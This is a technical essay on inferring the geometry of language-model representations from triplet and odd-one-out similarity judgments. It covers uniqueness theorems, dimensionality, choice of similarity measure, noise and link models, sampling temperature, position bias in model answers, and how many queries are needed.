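The theorems use Euclidean distance, which is stricter because a point that differs from an item by 0.1 in each of ten coordinates is about 0.32 away from it. Dividing the volume of the cube by the volume of a ball of radius 0.1 gives a lower bound for the Euclidean case.

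| Dimensions | Items needed, within 0.1 in each coordinate | Items needed, within a Euclidean distance of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | at least 32 |
| 3 | 125 | at least 239 |
| 5 | 3,125 | at least 19,000 |
| 10 | 9,765,625 | at least 3.9 billion |

Even by the more lenient standard, which requires 5^d points for d dimensions, the 5,000-word vocabulary that Schiekiera and colleagues used could cover at most five dimensions. The smallest hidden states in their study have 3,072 coordinates, and 5^3,072 has 2,148 digits.

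Hidden states may not spread evenly over all their coordinates. If a set of items varies in only k directions, the relevant number is 5^k, and a few thousand words could be enough for four or five directions. But someone who has only prompted triplets cannot examine the hidden states to check this.

The reply also assumes that the few directions are straight. Suppose the hidden states for temperature words lie along a half-circle of radius 1, with "freezing" at 0°, "lukewarm" at 90° and "boiling" at 180°. The straight-line distance between two words separated by an angle θ is 2 sin(θ/2), which increases with θ up to 180°, so ranking pairs by distance is the same as ranking them by angle. A straight line on which each word's position is proportional to its angle therefore gives the same answers, including all the quadruple comparisons.

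The two arrangements have different proportions. On the half-circle, boiling is 1.41 times as far from freezing as lukewarm is, and on the straight line it is twice as far. Shallower arcs also fit the answers, including one that Coda and Arias-Castro produce by halving every angle. An analyst who draws the map in a plane cannot tell from the answers whether the scale is straight or bent, no matter how many words lie along it. The theorem does not rule this out, because points along a curve do not fill any region of the plane.

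Theorems about curved spaces do not remove this ambiguity. *Recovering a metric from its full ordinal information* (Le Gouic, 2023) shows that complete quadruple comparisons determine the distances in a curved space up to a constant factor. But those distances are measured along the space, whereas Euclidean distances between hidden states are straight-line distances. Coda and Arias-Castro's theorem for the sphere needs only triplets, but it compares the true arrangement only with others on a sphere, so the analyst must already know that the items lie on one.

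### Spare dimensions

The theorems also assume the number of dimensions is known. With enough dimensions, a map can satisfy any ranking of the distances between items.

To see this, suppose each of n items has the value 1 on its own coordinate and 0 on all others. Every pair is √2 apart, so the items form a regular simplex. Giving two items a small value s on each other's coordinates brings them slightly closer together. Their squared distance falls from 2 to about 2 − 4s, while all the other squared distances change by much smaller amounts, of order s².

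The analyst can therefore choose a different small s for each pair, giving the largest to the pair that should be closest. If all these values are small enough, the distances follow exactly the chosen order. The construction uses n coordinates, but n − 1 dimensions are enough because n points always lie in a flat space of at most n − 1 dimensions (three points lie in a plane).

Here is the result for four words and a deliberately absurd ranking, in which dog is most similar to pine:

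| Pair | s | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| dog and pine | 0.06 | 1.330 |
| wolf and oak | 0.05 | 1.344 |
| dog and oak | 0.04 | 1.359 |
| wolf and pine | 0.03 | 1.373 |
| dog and wolf | 0.02 | 1.386 |
| oak and pine | 0.01 | 1.400 |

A perfect fit in n − 1 dimensions therefore shows only that the answers are consistent with one another, and is no evidence about the geometry of a model's representation. The answers would be inconsistent if they formed a cycle that no distances could satisfy, such as A being closer to B than to C, C being closer to A than to B, and B being closer to C than to A.

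Extra dimensions can also let a map fit every comparison while distorting the true proportions. If each item gets its own new dimension, where its coordinate is c and every other item's is 0, every squared distance between items increases by 2c², so no triplet or quadruple comparison changes. In the toy example, the squared distances from dog are 17 to wolf and 5 to cat. Adding 100 to both makes the distances 10.8 and 10.2, so wolf goes from being 1.84 times as far from dog as cat is to only 1.06 times as far.

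Something similar could happen in a real layer. Suppose hidden states vary independently along each direction, with a standard deviation of 1 in ten main directions and 0.1 in 3,000 minor ones. For two random items, the main directions contribute 20 to the squared distance on average, and the minor ones contribute 60. But the minor contribution varies much less from pair to pair, with a standard deviation of about 1.5, compared with 9 for the main contribution. The main directions therefore largely determine the order of the distances.

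A ten-dimensional map could then predict most triplets correctly and still exaggerate the differences between distances. If the main directions contribute 10 to one squared distance and 30 to another, and the remaining directions add about 60 to each, the second distance is 1.73 times the first on the map but only about 1.13 times the first across all the directions. The reply about a low effective dimension may therefore justify the order of the distances on a map, but not their ratios.

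### How many dimensions a ranking needs

Since n − 1 dimensions are always enough, it matters whether a random ranking would fit in far fewer. In *Dimension-Accuracy Tradeoffs in Contrastive Embeddings for Triplets, Terminals & Top-k Nearest Neighbors*, Chatziafratis and Indyk (2023) define the triplet dimension of a set of n items as the smallest number of dimensions in which a map can preserve all their triplets. They prove that for large n, the worst case is about n/2.

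Their proof compares two counts. The first is the number of possible sets of answers. The other n − 1 items can come in any order of similarity to a first item, the remaining n − 2 can come in any order of similarity to a second, and so on. So there are at least (n − 1)! × (n − 2)! × … × 1! possible sets, and the logarithm of this product grows like (n²/2) log n.

The second count is the number of sets of answers that maps in d dimensions can produce. Such a map consists of nd numbers. Each triplet answer depends on the sign of the difference between two squared distances, which is a quadratic polynomial in those numbers. A known theorem limits how many combinations of signs a collection of polynomials can have, and here the logarithm of that limit grows like nd log n. Maps in d dimensions can produce every possible set of answers only if nd is at least about n²/2, so d must be at least about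 n/2.

The count also shows when a good fit is informative. For 100 items, the formulas give more than 10^6,700 possible sets of answers, but maps in five dimensions can produce fewer than 10^2,700 of them. If a model's complete answers about 100 items fit five dimensions perfectly, luck is not a believable explanation. The n/2 figure applies to very large sets, though. For 100 items, the same formulas prove only that some rankings need at least 14 dimensions.

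A map that may make some mistakes needs fewer dimensions. Chatziafratis and Indyk note that dimensions proportional to log n are always enough if the map must preserve the order of two distances only when they differ by a factor of about log n or more. This guarantee is weak: for 1,000 items, log n is about 7, so, ignoring constants, it would not cover the comparison between wolf and cat, whose distances from dog differ by a factor of 1.84.

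Answers are even easier to fit when they involve only a few anchors. Chatziafratis and Indyk prove that if respondents only rank other items by their similarity to each of k anchors, k dimensions can accommodate any set of rankings. With two cue words as anchors, for example, the analyst can place every other word in a plane, using its rank from the first cue as one coordinate and its rank from the second cue as the other. The analyst then places each cue very far out in the negative direction along its own axis. At that range, a word's distance from a cue depends almost entirely on its coordinate along that cue's axis, so both rankings come out correctly.

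An auditor who asks a model to rank hundreds of words against ten cues can therefore always find a ten-dimensional map that fits the rankings perfectly. To learn anything from the fit, the auditor has to use more cues or fewer dimensions. The auditor has to choose the number of dimensions using evidence such as held-out triplet error, the share of triplets not used in fitting that the map predicts wrongly.

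### Distance, cosine and inner product

The analyst also has to know which similarity measure the answers reflect. Common choices are Euclidean distance, cosine similarity and the inner product. The inner product is cosine similarity without dividing by the vectors' lengths, so it tends to give longer vectors higher scores.

One formula connects the three measures. For vectors x and y,

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2(x · y),

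where ‖x‖ is the length of x and x · y is the inner product. If all vectors have the same length, the first two terms on the right are constant, so a smaller distance always means a larger inner product. Cosine similarity is then the inner product divided by a constant. All three measures give the same triplets.

For a single triplet, the condition is weaker. The anchor's length affects both candidates equally, so the measures agree whenever the two candidates have the same length.

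When lengths differ, each measure can choose a different nearest item. Suppose that the toy layer, with dog at (2, 1), wolf at (6, 2) and cat at (1, 3), also contains "animal" at (5, 9):

| Compared with dog | Euclidean distance | Cosine similarity | Inner product |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | **2.24** | 0.71 | 5 |
| wolf | 4.12 | **0.99** | 14 |
| animal | 8.54 | 0.83 | **19** |

Cat is most similar to dog by distance, wolf by cosine and animal by inner product. If the analyst rescales all four vectors to length 1, the distances from dog become 0.77 for cat, 0.14 for wolf and 0.59 for animal. Wolf is then the most similar to dog by all three measures.

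The inner product differs from closeness in other ways too. The inner product of dog with itself is 5, less than its inner product with wolf. A long vector can also be the most similar item to nearly everything else, as "animal" is to dog, wolf and cat. If closeness means Euclidean distance, points in a plane can match this pattern for only a few items. Two items with the same nearest neighbour must be more than 60° apart as seen from that neighbour, so at most five items can share one. If "animal" were the most similar word to six others, no arrangement of points in a plane could fit the answers, even though they were produced from two numbers per word.

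A Euclidean map with more dimensions would fit judgments based on inner products. The analyst can give each item its own extra coordinate, chosen so that all the vectors have the same length. No two items share an extra coordinate, so the inner products between different items do not change. With equal lengths, Euclidean distance ranks the pairs by similarity exactly as the inner product did. An analyst who wrongly assumes Euclidean distance may therefore find a map that fits perfectly and mistake the extra dimensions for features of the model.

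An analyst who computes triplets chooses the measure and can report it, but one who prompts a model for them does not know which of the three measures the answers follow, if any. A good fit to a Euclidean map does not show that the answers follow Euclidean distance, because answers based on inner products can also fit such a map well.

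## What noisy answers add and what they hide

The uniqueness theorems assume that a respondent always picks the closer item, but people often disagree about which item that is. In *Adaptively Learning the Crowd Kernel*, Tamuz, Liu and colleagues (2011) asked online workers which of two letters of the alphabet was more similar to a third. Two workers gave the same answer only 58% of the time. If every worker had the same chance of picking the more popular answer, that chance would be 70%, since 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58.

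Errors can carry information about the distances being compared, because respondents usually make more of them when the two distances are nearly equal. An analyst who knows exactly how the error rate depends on the distances can work backwards from the error rate to the distances. A noise model is an assumption about this dependence.

### Common noise models

In the simplest model, the respondent gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability. Vankadara, Lohaus and colleagues (2019), in *Insights into Ordinal Embedding Algorithms*, use this model to test programs that fit maps. If an analyst asks each question many times, the majority answer will be the right one, but the analyst learns nothing more from the frequencies, because a respondent with a 10% error rate picks the closer item 90% of the time whether it is closer by 1% or by a factor of ten.

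In more realistic models, close calls produce more errors. Vankadara and colleagues also test one that adds a random, normally distributed error to each distance before comparing the two. Most other models give each candidate a weight that falls with its distance from the anchor, and the respondent picks a candidate with a probability proportional to its weight. If B is at squared distance b from the anchor and C is at squared distance c, then

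P(B) = w(b) / (w(b) + w(c)).

The models differ in the weight function w:

| Model | Weight at squared distance x |
|---|---|
| Logistic | e^(−x) |
| Crowd kernel | 1 / (μ + x) |
| t-STE | (1 + x/α)^(−(α + 1)/2) |

With the logistic weights, the formula simplifies to P(B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − c)), so P(B) depends only on b − c, the difference between the squared distances. Van der Maaten and Weinberger's *Stochastic Triplet Embedding* (2012) builds a fitting method, known as STE, on this rule, which is called the logistic link.

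With the crowd kernel's weights, the formula becomes P(B) = (μ + c) / (2μ + b + c). When μ is zero, only the ratio of the two distances matters. Tamuz and colleagues chose this form because many perceptual systems behave the same way at every scale. They added a small positive μ because without it the map could double in size without changing any probability, which may cause numerical problems during fitting.

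The t-STE model, also from van der Maaten and Weinberger, uses a heavy-tailed weight, which falls slowly at large distances. A respondent who follows it still makes some mistakes on easy questions. When α and μ are both 1, the t-STE and crowd kernel models are identical.

In the toy example, the squared distances from dog are 5 to cat and 17 to wolf. The next table gives the probability of picking cat, and shows what happens when the whole arrangement shrinks or grows:

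| Noise model | A tenth of the size | Original size | Twice the size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong 10% of the time | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Logistic | 53% | 99.9994% | over 99.9999% |
| Crowd kernel, μ = 0 | 77% | 77% | 77% |
| t-STE, α = 1 | 53% | 75% | 77% |

For odd-one-out judgments, the usual model is a softmax over the three pairs. If s(i, j) is the similarity of items i and j, the probability that the respondent treats them as the similar pair, leaving k as the odd one out, is

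e^s(i, j) / (e^s(i, j) + e^s(i, k) + e^s(j, k)).

The similarity is often an inner product. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025), for example, uses inner products between a model's embeddings of images to predict people's choices. In the toy layer, the inner products are 14 for dog and wolf, 12 for wolf and cat, and 5 for dog and cat. The softmax makes cat the odd one out 88% of the time, dog 12% and wolf about 0.01%. Human judgments vary too. *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) estimates from the agreement between people that predictions of individual odd-one-out choices can be only about 68% accurate.

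### Reading distances from frequencies

Suppose a respondent who follows the logistic link picks wolf over cat 73% of the time. The squared distances then differ by the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the frequency of the more popular answer. For 73% the difference is about 1, for 88% about 2, and for 95% about 3. A respondent who never made mistakes would answer "wolf" every time in all three cases, so the analyst could not distinguish a difference of 1 from a difference of 2 or 3.

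This extra information resolves some ambiguities that perfect answers leave. For example, perfect answers about temperature words cannot show whether the words lie on a straight line or a half-circle. On a half-circle of radius 1, the squared distance from "freezing" is 2 to "lukewarm" (at 90°) and 4 to "boiling" (at 180°), so the respondent picks "lukewarm" as closer 88% of the time. We can scale the straight line to give the same 88%. But if "chilly" is at 45°, the respondent says "freezing" is closer to "chilly" than to "lukewarm" 80% of the time on the half-circle and only 62% of the time on the line.

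Unlike perfect Euclidean triplets, logistic answers also determine the size of the arrangement, but only relative to the noise level. If the respondent becomes less reliable and every log-odds halves, the effect is the same as if every squared distance had halved, so an analyst who doesn't know the noise level doesn't know the scale either.

The method works best when the respondent is unsure. If the respondent chooses one option in 73 of 100 answers, the estimated difference is 1, with a standard error of about 0.23. For cat and wolf in the toy example, the difference is 12, so a logistic respondent would make a mistake about once in 163,000 answers. A hundred answers would almost certainly all be "cat", and we could conclude only that the difference is probably more than about 3.

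### From differences to distances

Each frequency gives the difference between two squared distances from the same anchor. Jain, Jamieson and Nowak (2016), in *Finite Sample Prediction and Recovery Bounds for Ordinal Embedding*, show that these differences are enough to recover the distances.

We can add these differences together to compare pairs that have no item in common. A triplet with wolf as the anchor gives the squared distance from dog to wolf minus that from wolf to oak. A triplet with oak as the anchor gives the squared distance from wolf to oak minus that from oak to pine. Their sum is the squared distance from dog to wolf minus that from oak to pine. The differences therefore determine every squared distance up to one constant added to all of them, so knowing a single squared distance would give us the rest.

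Adding the same number to every squared distance changes their average but none of the differences between them, so more triplets cannot reveal the constant directly. But Jain and colleagues prove that the differences determine the constant if the items lie in d dimensions and there are more than d + 2 of them.

Take four items at 0, 1, 2 and 3 on a line. Three pairs have a squared distance of 1, two have 4 and one has 9, so the average is 20/6 = 10/3. An analyst who has only the differences can guess any value for one pair, work out the others from it and subtract their average. The guess cancels out, and the result is the centred distance matrix:

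| Position | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 0 | −7/3 | 2/3 | 17/3 |
| **1** | −7/3 | 0 | −7/3 | 2/3 |
| **2** | 2/3 | −7/3 | 0 | −7/3 |
| **3** | 17/3 | 2/3 | −7/3 | 0 |

An eigenvector of a matrix is a list of numbers that the matrix only multiplies by a constant, called the eigenvalue. Here (1, −3, 3, −1) is an eigenvector. The first row gives 0 × 1 + (−7/3) × (−3) + (2/3) × 3 + (17/3) × (−1) = 10/3. The other rows give −10, 10 and −10/3, so the eigenvalue is 10/3.

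The four eigenvalues are 6, 10/3, −8/3 and −20/3. The second largest equals the missing average, so adding it to every off-diagonal entry restores the squared distances 1, 4 and 9.

This works because the numbers 1, −3, 3 and −1 add up to zero, and still do after we multiply each by its item's position (0 − 3 + 6 − 3) or by the square of that position (0 − 3 + 12 − 9). The squared distance from any point x to an item at y is x² − 2xy + y², so when we weight the four squared distances by these numbers, each of the three terms cancels. The true matrix of squared distances therefore turns the list into zeros. The centred matrix differs from the true one only by the subtracted average, so it multiplies the list by that average.

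In d dimensions, there are d + 2 such conditions: one for the sum, one for each coordinate and one for the squared lengths. If n is greater than d + 2, a list of n numbers can satisfy them all without being all zeros. Jain and colleagues prove that the resulting eigenvalue is always the second largest, so the analyst knows which one to use.

The result also shows why we need to know the number of dimensions. With enough spare dimensions, we could add a constant to every squared distance and still match all the frequencies, but this is impossible in a fixed, low number of dimensions. If we add 1 to every squared distance in the example, neighbouring items are √2 ≈ 1.41 apart and the items at 0 and 2 are √5 ≈ 2.24 apart, but on a line the second distance would have to be twice the first.

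If the link is known and the frequencies are exact, four items are enough to determine a line exactly, whereas the theorems for perfect answers required the items to fill a region densely.

### The price of a flat link

In practice, the analyst has to estimate the frequencies, and small errors in them can become large errors in distance. The logistic link rises from 50% to 73% as the difference goes from 0 to 1, but only from 98.2% to 99.3% as it goes from 4 to 5. An error of one percentage point in the frequency there changes the estimated difference by almost one unit.

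Jain and colleagues' limit on the average squared error is proportional to 1/C_f², where C_f is the smallest slope of the link over the range the analyst allows. That range depends on γ, an upper limit on the squared distance of any item from the centre of the map. For the logistic link, they use C_f = e^(−6γ)/4. When γ is 1, C_f is about 0.00062 and 1/C_f² is about 2.6 million. When γ is 2, 1/C_f² is about 420 billion.

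The limit shrinks only with the square root of the number of answers, so an analyst would need about 7 trillion times as many to offset a factor of 2.6 million.

The factor is larger than necessary because the exponent 6γ comes from a rough estimate of the largest possible difference. If every item is within 1 of the centre, no two items are more than 2 apart, so two squared distances differ by at most 4. Using the slope of the logistic link at 4, which is about 0.018, reduces the factor from 2.6 million to about 3,200. The limit also describes the worst case, so actual errors may be far smaller. But the factor still grows exponentially with γ, because a logistic respondent almost never makes a mistake when comparing very unequal distances.

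These figures apply to the centred distances. Jain and colleagues prove that the final estimate, with the constant restored, also approaches the truth as the number of answers grows, but they do not establish how quickly.

### If the link is unknown

Everything so far depends on knowing the link. A preference of 77% means that two squared distances differ by 1.2 under the logistic link, but that one is 3.4 times the other under the crowd kernel with μ = 0.

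An analyst who assumes the wrong link will get the wrong proportions. Suppose a respondent who follows the crowd kernel judges four items at 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the analyst assumes the logistic link and applies the eigenvalue formula to the exact frequencies, the estimated distances from the first item are in the ratio 1 : 1.85 : 2.20 instead of 1 : 2 : 3. No points on a line match all the estimated distances, so the analyst might notice the error from the poor fit. But a three-dimensional map could match all the frequencies perfectly under the wrong link.

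One check uses three questions about the same three items, with each item as the anchor in turn. In all the weight models above, the three odds must multiply to 1. Suppose a respondent picks wolf over cat as more similar to dog with odds of 4 to 1, and cat over dog as more similar to wolf with odds of 1 to 2. The odds of picking dog over wolf as more similar to cat must then be 1 to 2. If the answers break this rule, the respondent doesn't follow any of these models. The check can't distinguish between the models, because the rule holds for every weight function.

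Suppose the analyst knows only that the link is the same for every question and that a larger advantage in closeness always makes a choice more likely. The majority answers still give the correct triplets, so the theorems for perfect answers apply. The frequencies also reveal comparisons between pairs that have no item in common. For example, the respondent might pick dog over oak as closer to wolf 95% of the time, and pine over wolf as closer to oak 90% of the time. Both questions compare another pair with wolf and oak. The respondent chooses dog and wolf over that pair more often, so dog and wolf must be closer together than oak and pine.

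Noisy triplets can therefore supply every quadruple comparison, even with an unknown link. With these comparisons, an analyst could detect the stretched cluster of animals on a line, which is impossible with perfect triplets. The analyst still couldn't tell the half-circle of temperature words from the straight line, because some choice of link can always account for the difference in their proportions.

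If the link can vary from question to question, only the majority answers are reliable. A map can still help predict new answers, since Jain and colleagues' limits on prediction error do not require a link.

### Temperature and access to probabilities

A language model computes a score, or logit, for every token (a word or part of one) in its vocabulary, then samples the next token with probability proportional to e^(logit/τ), where τ is the sampling temperature. If the answer is a single token and only two answers are possible, the probability of the higher-scoring one is 1 / (1 + e^(−g/τ)), where g is the gap between their logits. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, point out that this matches a standard formula in economics for noisy choices.

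The logistic curve is therefore built into how these models produce answers, but it applies to logits. Sampling doesn't guarantee that the gap between two logits is proportional to the difference between two squared distances in some low-dimensional space, so the analyst also has to assume this to use Jain and colleagues' theorem.

The temperature changes how often the model gives each answer without changing the logits. With a logit gap of 1, the model picks the higher-scoring answer 62% of the time at a temperature of 2, 73% at 1, 88% at 0.5 and 99.995% at 0.1. As the temperature approaches zero, the model gives the same answer every time, so the answers depend only on the order of the logits and no longer reveal the size of the gap. Repeating a question at temperature zero also repeats any mistake.

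A lower temperature makes a map larger, so analysts who compare the sizes of two models' maps need to know both temperatures. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, ran each of their 77 models at its default sampling settings, which may not produce the same amount of noise across models. They also drew 35,000 questions per model at random from 341,376 possible sets of three words, so most sets came up once or not at all. With so few repeats, an analyst cannot estimate how often a model gives each answer to a question and has to rely on a noise model to combine the answers in one map.

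Access to the logits avoids the sampling problem. Buchanan and Foster read them from open-weight models, where a single run gives the exact gap. For closed models, they estimated the same quantities from repeated answers. At temperature 1, estimating a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 500 answers, and estimating a gap of 5 with the same standard error takes about 15,000.

The formula describes a single token, so it does not cover models that write out their reasoning before they answer. In these models, much of the randomness comes from differences in the reasoning, and the frequency of the final answer need not follow a logistic curve. Setting the temperature to zero does not necessarily remove this randomness. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) found that two reasoning models still gave varying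 verdicts on identical calls at that setting.

### Preference for an option's position

A model may also be biased towards whichever option comes first. If this bias adds a fixed amount s to the log-odds of the first option, the answers depend on the order of the options as well as the distances. Suppose wolf is closer to dog than cat is, the log-odds of picking wolf are 0.5 without the bias, and s is 1. The model then picks wolf 82% of the time when it comes first (log-odds of 1.5) and 38% of the time when it comes second (log-odds of −0.5).

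Asking the question a thousand times in the first order would make the estimate of 82% more precise, but the estimated difference would still be three times too large. In the second order, the majority answer would be wrong. If the analyst always put the same word first, that word would appear too close to every anchor, and it would end up too near the centre of the map.

Swapping the options solves the problem in this example, because the average of 1.5 and −0.5 is 0.5, the correct value. The analyst has to average the log-odds rather than the frequencies, which average 60% and would give a difference of only 0.4. At temperature zero, the model would pick the first option both times, so the two answers would not show which item is closer.

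Measurements from 2026 suggest that an option's position can strongly affect the choice when the options are hard to tell apart. Zarei and colleagues asked four models to choose the better of two summaries of a news article, then swapped the summaries and asked again. The models contradicted themselves by picking the same position both times for 24% to 53% of the pairs, depending on the model and the prompt layout. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reports a median of 40% across 27 runs in which mostly older models chose between two texts. The share of answers that went to the first option ranged from 11% to 92%.

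Other results show weaker position preferences. *PerSo* (2026) asked models to choose between two people trying to persuade someone. Of the 15 models, 12 picked the first option between 45% and 58% of the time, and the other three favoured the second. *CCD-Bench* (2025) found a negligible effect of position among ten options, but it combined the answers of 17 models, so opposite preferences could have cancelled out.

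The effect is usually smaller when capable models answer questions with a clear right answer. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that shuffling the options on a law school admission test changed 0.5% to 6.2% of frontier models' answers. Small models changed 25% to 30% of their answers, but the changes helped and hurt about equally often, which suggests random errors rather than a preference for a position.

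Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, placed the correct answer to general-knowledge questions in each of four positions in turn. The gap in accuracy between the best and worst positions was 2 to 8 percentage points for GPT-5.2, depending on the prompt, and up to 57 for Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model. GPT-5.2 was less consistent in other languages, with a gap of 21 points in Chinese.

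None of these studies tested similarity judgments. Many triplets have no clear right answer, such as whether a banjo is more like a lion or a car, so the studies' results for close calls are probably the better guide. A strong model can also have both real knowledge and a position preference. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models had to tell original research from a version with a planted flaw. Claude Opus 4.6 showed one of the clearest position effects, yet when it succeeded in only one of the two orders, its explanation identified the flaw 92% of the time.

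An analyst cannot correct for position by measuring one value of s for each model, because the preferred position can change with the prompt. When Zarei and colleagues put the article before the two summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 picked the first position in both orders for 52% of the pairs and the second for 1%. When they put the article after the summaries, it picked the first for 7% and the second for 26%. The models favoured the summary next to the article in seven of the eight combinations of model and layout. Moving the anchor in a triplet question from before the candidates to after them might have a similar effect.

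More options can make the problem worse. In *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026), models choosing among up to 160 options increasingly favoured the early ones. Reversing the numbering did not remove the pattern, so the models were responding to position and not just to low numbers. But *GYROval* (2026) cites evidence that labels such as "A" matter more than position. An analyst using a task like Schiekiera and colleagues' choice of two words from 16 would therefore have to shuffle the list and any labels many times.

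Li and colleagues found smaller effects in most models with step-by-step reasoning, and almost none in a version of DeepSeek-V3.2 that reasons at length. *GYROval* notes that step-by-step prompting does not eliminate the preference, and concludes that reordering the options is the only workable remedy when a closed model returns just text.

Letting the model answer "equal" is less reliable. In Zarei and colleagues' basic comparison, this option made answers less consistent across the two orders in six of eight settings. In a second procedure, the models judged criteria such as coherence and fluency separately. Offering the option and asking for a written analysis before the answer reduced disagreement by 44% to 65%, compared with doing neither. But the models then called half to two-thirds of the pairs equal in both orders, so much of the gain came from declining to choose.

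The order of a model's preferences seems to be more stable than their strength. Buchanan and Foster asked twelve models to choose between investments, and each model's rankings were almost perfectly consistent. Yet changing an option's position, or adding a clearly inferior third option, could change how strongly a model preferred one investment to another. Zarei and colleagues also found few contradictions once they kept only the judgments that stayed the same when the two summaries were swapped. Among sets of three summaries where all three comparisons met this condition, at most 1.7% formed a cycle, although in some settings fewer than a sixth of the sets met it.

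If similarity judgments behave the same way, swapping the options and keeping only the consistent answers should give fairly reliable triplets. The exact frequencies, which Jain and colleagues' method uses to recover distances, would be much less trustworthy.

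## How many questions are needed

Asking a model about every triplet is practical only for short lists of items. A list of n items has n(n − 1)(n − 2)/2 triplets, so doubling its length requires about eight times as many questions. Asking each question a second time with the options swapped, to cancel a preference for one position, doubles the total. Predicting most triplets correctly takes far fewer questions than settling every one exactly.

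The THINGS database contains images of 1,854 kinds of object, which can form 1,854 × 1,853 × 1,852 / 2, or about 3.18 billion, anchored triplets. An odd-one-out question has no anchor, so there are only a third as many possible questions, about 1.06 billion. Studdiford and colleagues, who took their test words from THINGS, report that 12,340 online participants gave 4.7 million odd-one-out judgments about these objects, or about 380 per participant. The public data splits contain about 4.58 million of these judgments, which cover at most 0.43% of the possible odd-one-out questions.

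### A lower bound from counting cells

Many of the missing answers follow from those already collected. If "lion" is closer to "tiger" than to "car", and closer to "car" than to "banjo", then it must be closer to "tiger" than to "banjo". When the items lie in few dimensions, geometry rules out further combinations of answers. Jamieson and Nowak used this in *Low-Dimensional Embedding using Adaptively Selected Ordinal Data* to calculate a lower bound on the number of questions any strategy needs.

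Suppose the analyst knows the exact positions of k items in d dimensions and wants to add another. The answers to all the questions with the new item as anchor rank the k known items by their distance from it. Each answer shows which side of the perpendicular bisector between two known items the new item is on. Together the bisectors divide the space into cells, and all points in a cell produce the same ranking. Four items in a plane have six bisectors, which normally form 18 cells, so only 18 of the 24 orders of four items can occur.

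With many items, the number of cells is about

k^(2d) / (2^d d!).

A set of k items in d dimensions has about k²/2 bisectors, one for each pair. These divide the space into cells, and all points within a cell rank the items by distance in the same order. The number of cells is close to the number of ways to choose d bisectors, which is about (k²/2)^d / d!. For 100 items in a plane, the formula gives 12.5 million cells, whereas 100 items can be ordered in about 10^158 ways.

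Each question has two possible answers, so in the worst case an answer rules out no more than half of the remaining cells. Finding the right cell among 12.5 million therefore takes at least 24 questions. In general, the minimum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of cells, which is 2d log₂ k − d − log₂(d!). For a fixed number of dimensions, this grows in proportion to d log k. Adding it up over all n items gives a total of order dn log n, which leaves out a constant factor.

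The bound holds even if the analyst chooses each question based on all the earlier answers. The true minimum could be higher, because the bound is for an easier task in which the analyst learns each item's exact position without further questions after finding its cell.

To apply the bound to THINGS, we need a value for d. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* used 50 dimensions to describe the similarities in each model and found that its main results did not depend on this choice. Fifty is a reasonable working value, but nobody has established that it is the true one. For 1,854 items in 50 dimensions, summing the logarithms of the cell counts gives a bound of about 1.2 million questions.

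### Why random questions leave gaps

Jamieson and Nowak also prove that an analyst who picks questions at random needs far more than this minimum. To have a better than even chance of settling every triplet, the analyst must ask on the order of n³ random questions, a fixed share of all the triplets.

The reason is that only a few questions separate a cell from its neighbours. A cell in d dimensions has at least d walls, each part of a bisector that corresponds to one question. If the analyst has not asked that question, the new item could be on either side of the wall. For a single new item, if the analyst has asked a random fraction f of the questions, the chance that these include d particular ones is about f^d. This chance reaches one half when f is 71% in a plane and 98.6% in 50 dimensions.

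Jain and colleagues prove that on the order of dn log n random questions are enough to predict triplets well on average, even if the answers are noisy. This is much more encouraging than the n³ result, which applies when every triplet has to be right. A map of THINGS that predicts 99% of the triplets correctly still gets 32 million wrong. Crossing one wall only swaps two neighbours in the new item's ranking, so an analyst who puts the item on the wrong side makes just one error among the triplets with that item as the anchor. This error hardly affects the average, but it means that not every triplet is right.

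If only prediction matters, the logarithm may be unnecessary. In *Optimal Sample Complexity of Contrastive Learning*, Alon, Avdiukhin and colleagues (2023) ask how many random triplets it takes to reach a chosen error rate. When d is smaller than n, order nd triplets are necessary and sufficient. If the similarities need not fit any low-dimensional space, the number rises to order n², still far below the roughly n³ possible triplets. The same results hold for quadruple comparisons, even though there are about n⁴ of those, and the nd result also holds for cosine similarity. For THINGS, nd is 92,700, but this is not a recommended sample size because the constant factor is unknown.

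### Sorting and adaptive questions

Sorting makes most of the questions unnecessary without assuming anything about geometry. To rank the other items by their closeness to "lion", the analyst inserts them one at a time into a ranked list. The first question compares the new item with the middle item in the list, the second with the middle item in the remaining half, and so on. Inserting an item into a list of 1,000 takes about ten questions. Repeating the whole ranking with each item in turn as the anchor takes at most n(n − 1) log₂(n − 1) questions, which is about 37 million for THINGS, or 1.2% of the triplets.

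This guarantee is proved, but it assumes error-free answers. One mistake can send an item to the wrong half of the list, so that later questions compare it with the wrong neighbours. The analyst also has to wait for each answer before choosing the next question within a ranking, although rankings for different anchors can proceed in parallel.

Jamieson and Nowak use geometry to skip some of the questions in the sorting procedure. Before asking a question, their program checks, for each of the two possible answers, whether a map could satisfy that answer and all the earlier ones. If only one answer works, the program records it without asking. In tests with up to 30 items in one, two and three dimensions, this took far fewer questions than sorting alone.

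They conjecture that the procedure needs only order dn log n questions, which would match their lower bound. They argue informally that once k items are in place, locating the next one takes about d log k questions. The new item's cell is then so small that it behaves almost like a fixed point, so adding the item to each of the k earlier items' rankings takes only about d/k more questions per ranking. That is about d more questions in total, which is few compared with d log k.

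The method also has to check whether any map satisfies a given set of triplets. This is a difficult search problem, and a program may miss a map that exists. It would then infer an answer that the earlier answers did not determine. In the tests with 30 items, Jamieson and Nowak saw only a few such mistakes in about 3,000 checks, but larger problems might produce more.

Anderton, Pavlu and Aslam (2018) avoid this search in *Revealing the Basis*. Their program finds two items at opposite ends of the set, ranks all the others by distance from each end, and uses the items near the line between the two ends as a ruler. It then looks for another pair of end items far from that line and builds a second ruler, ideally at right angles to the first. Each item's position along the rulers gives its coordinates.

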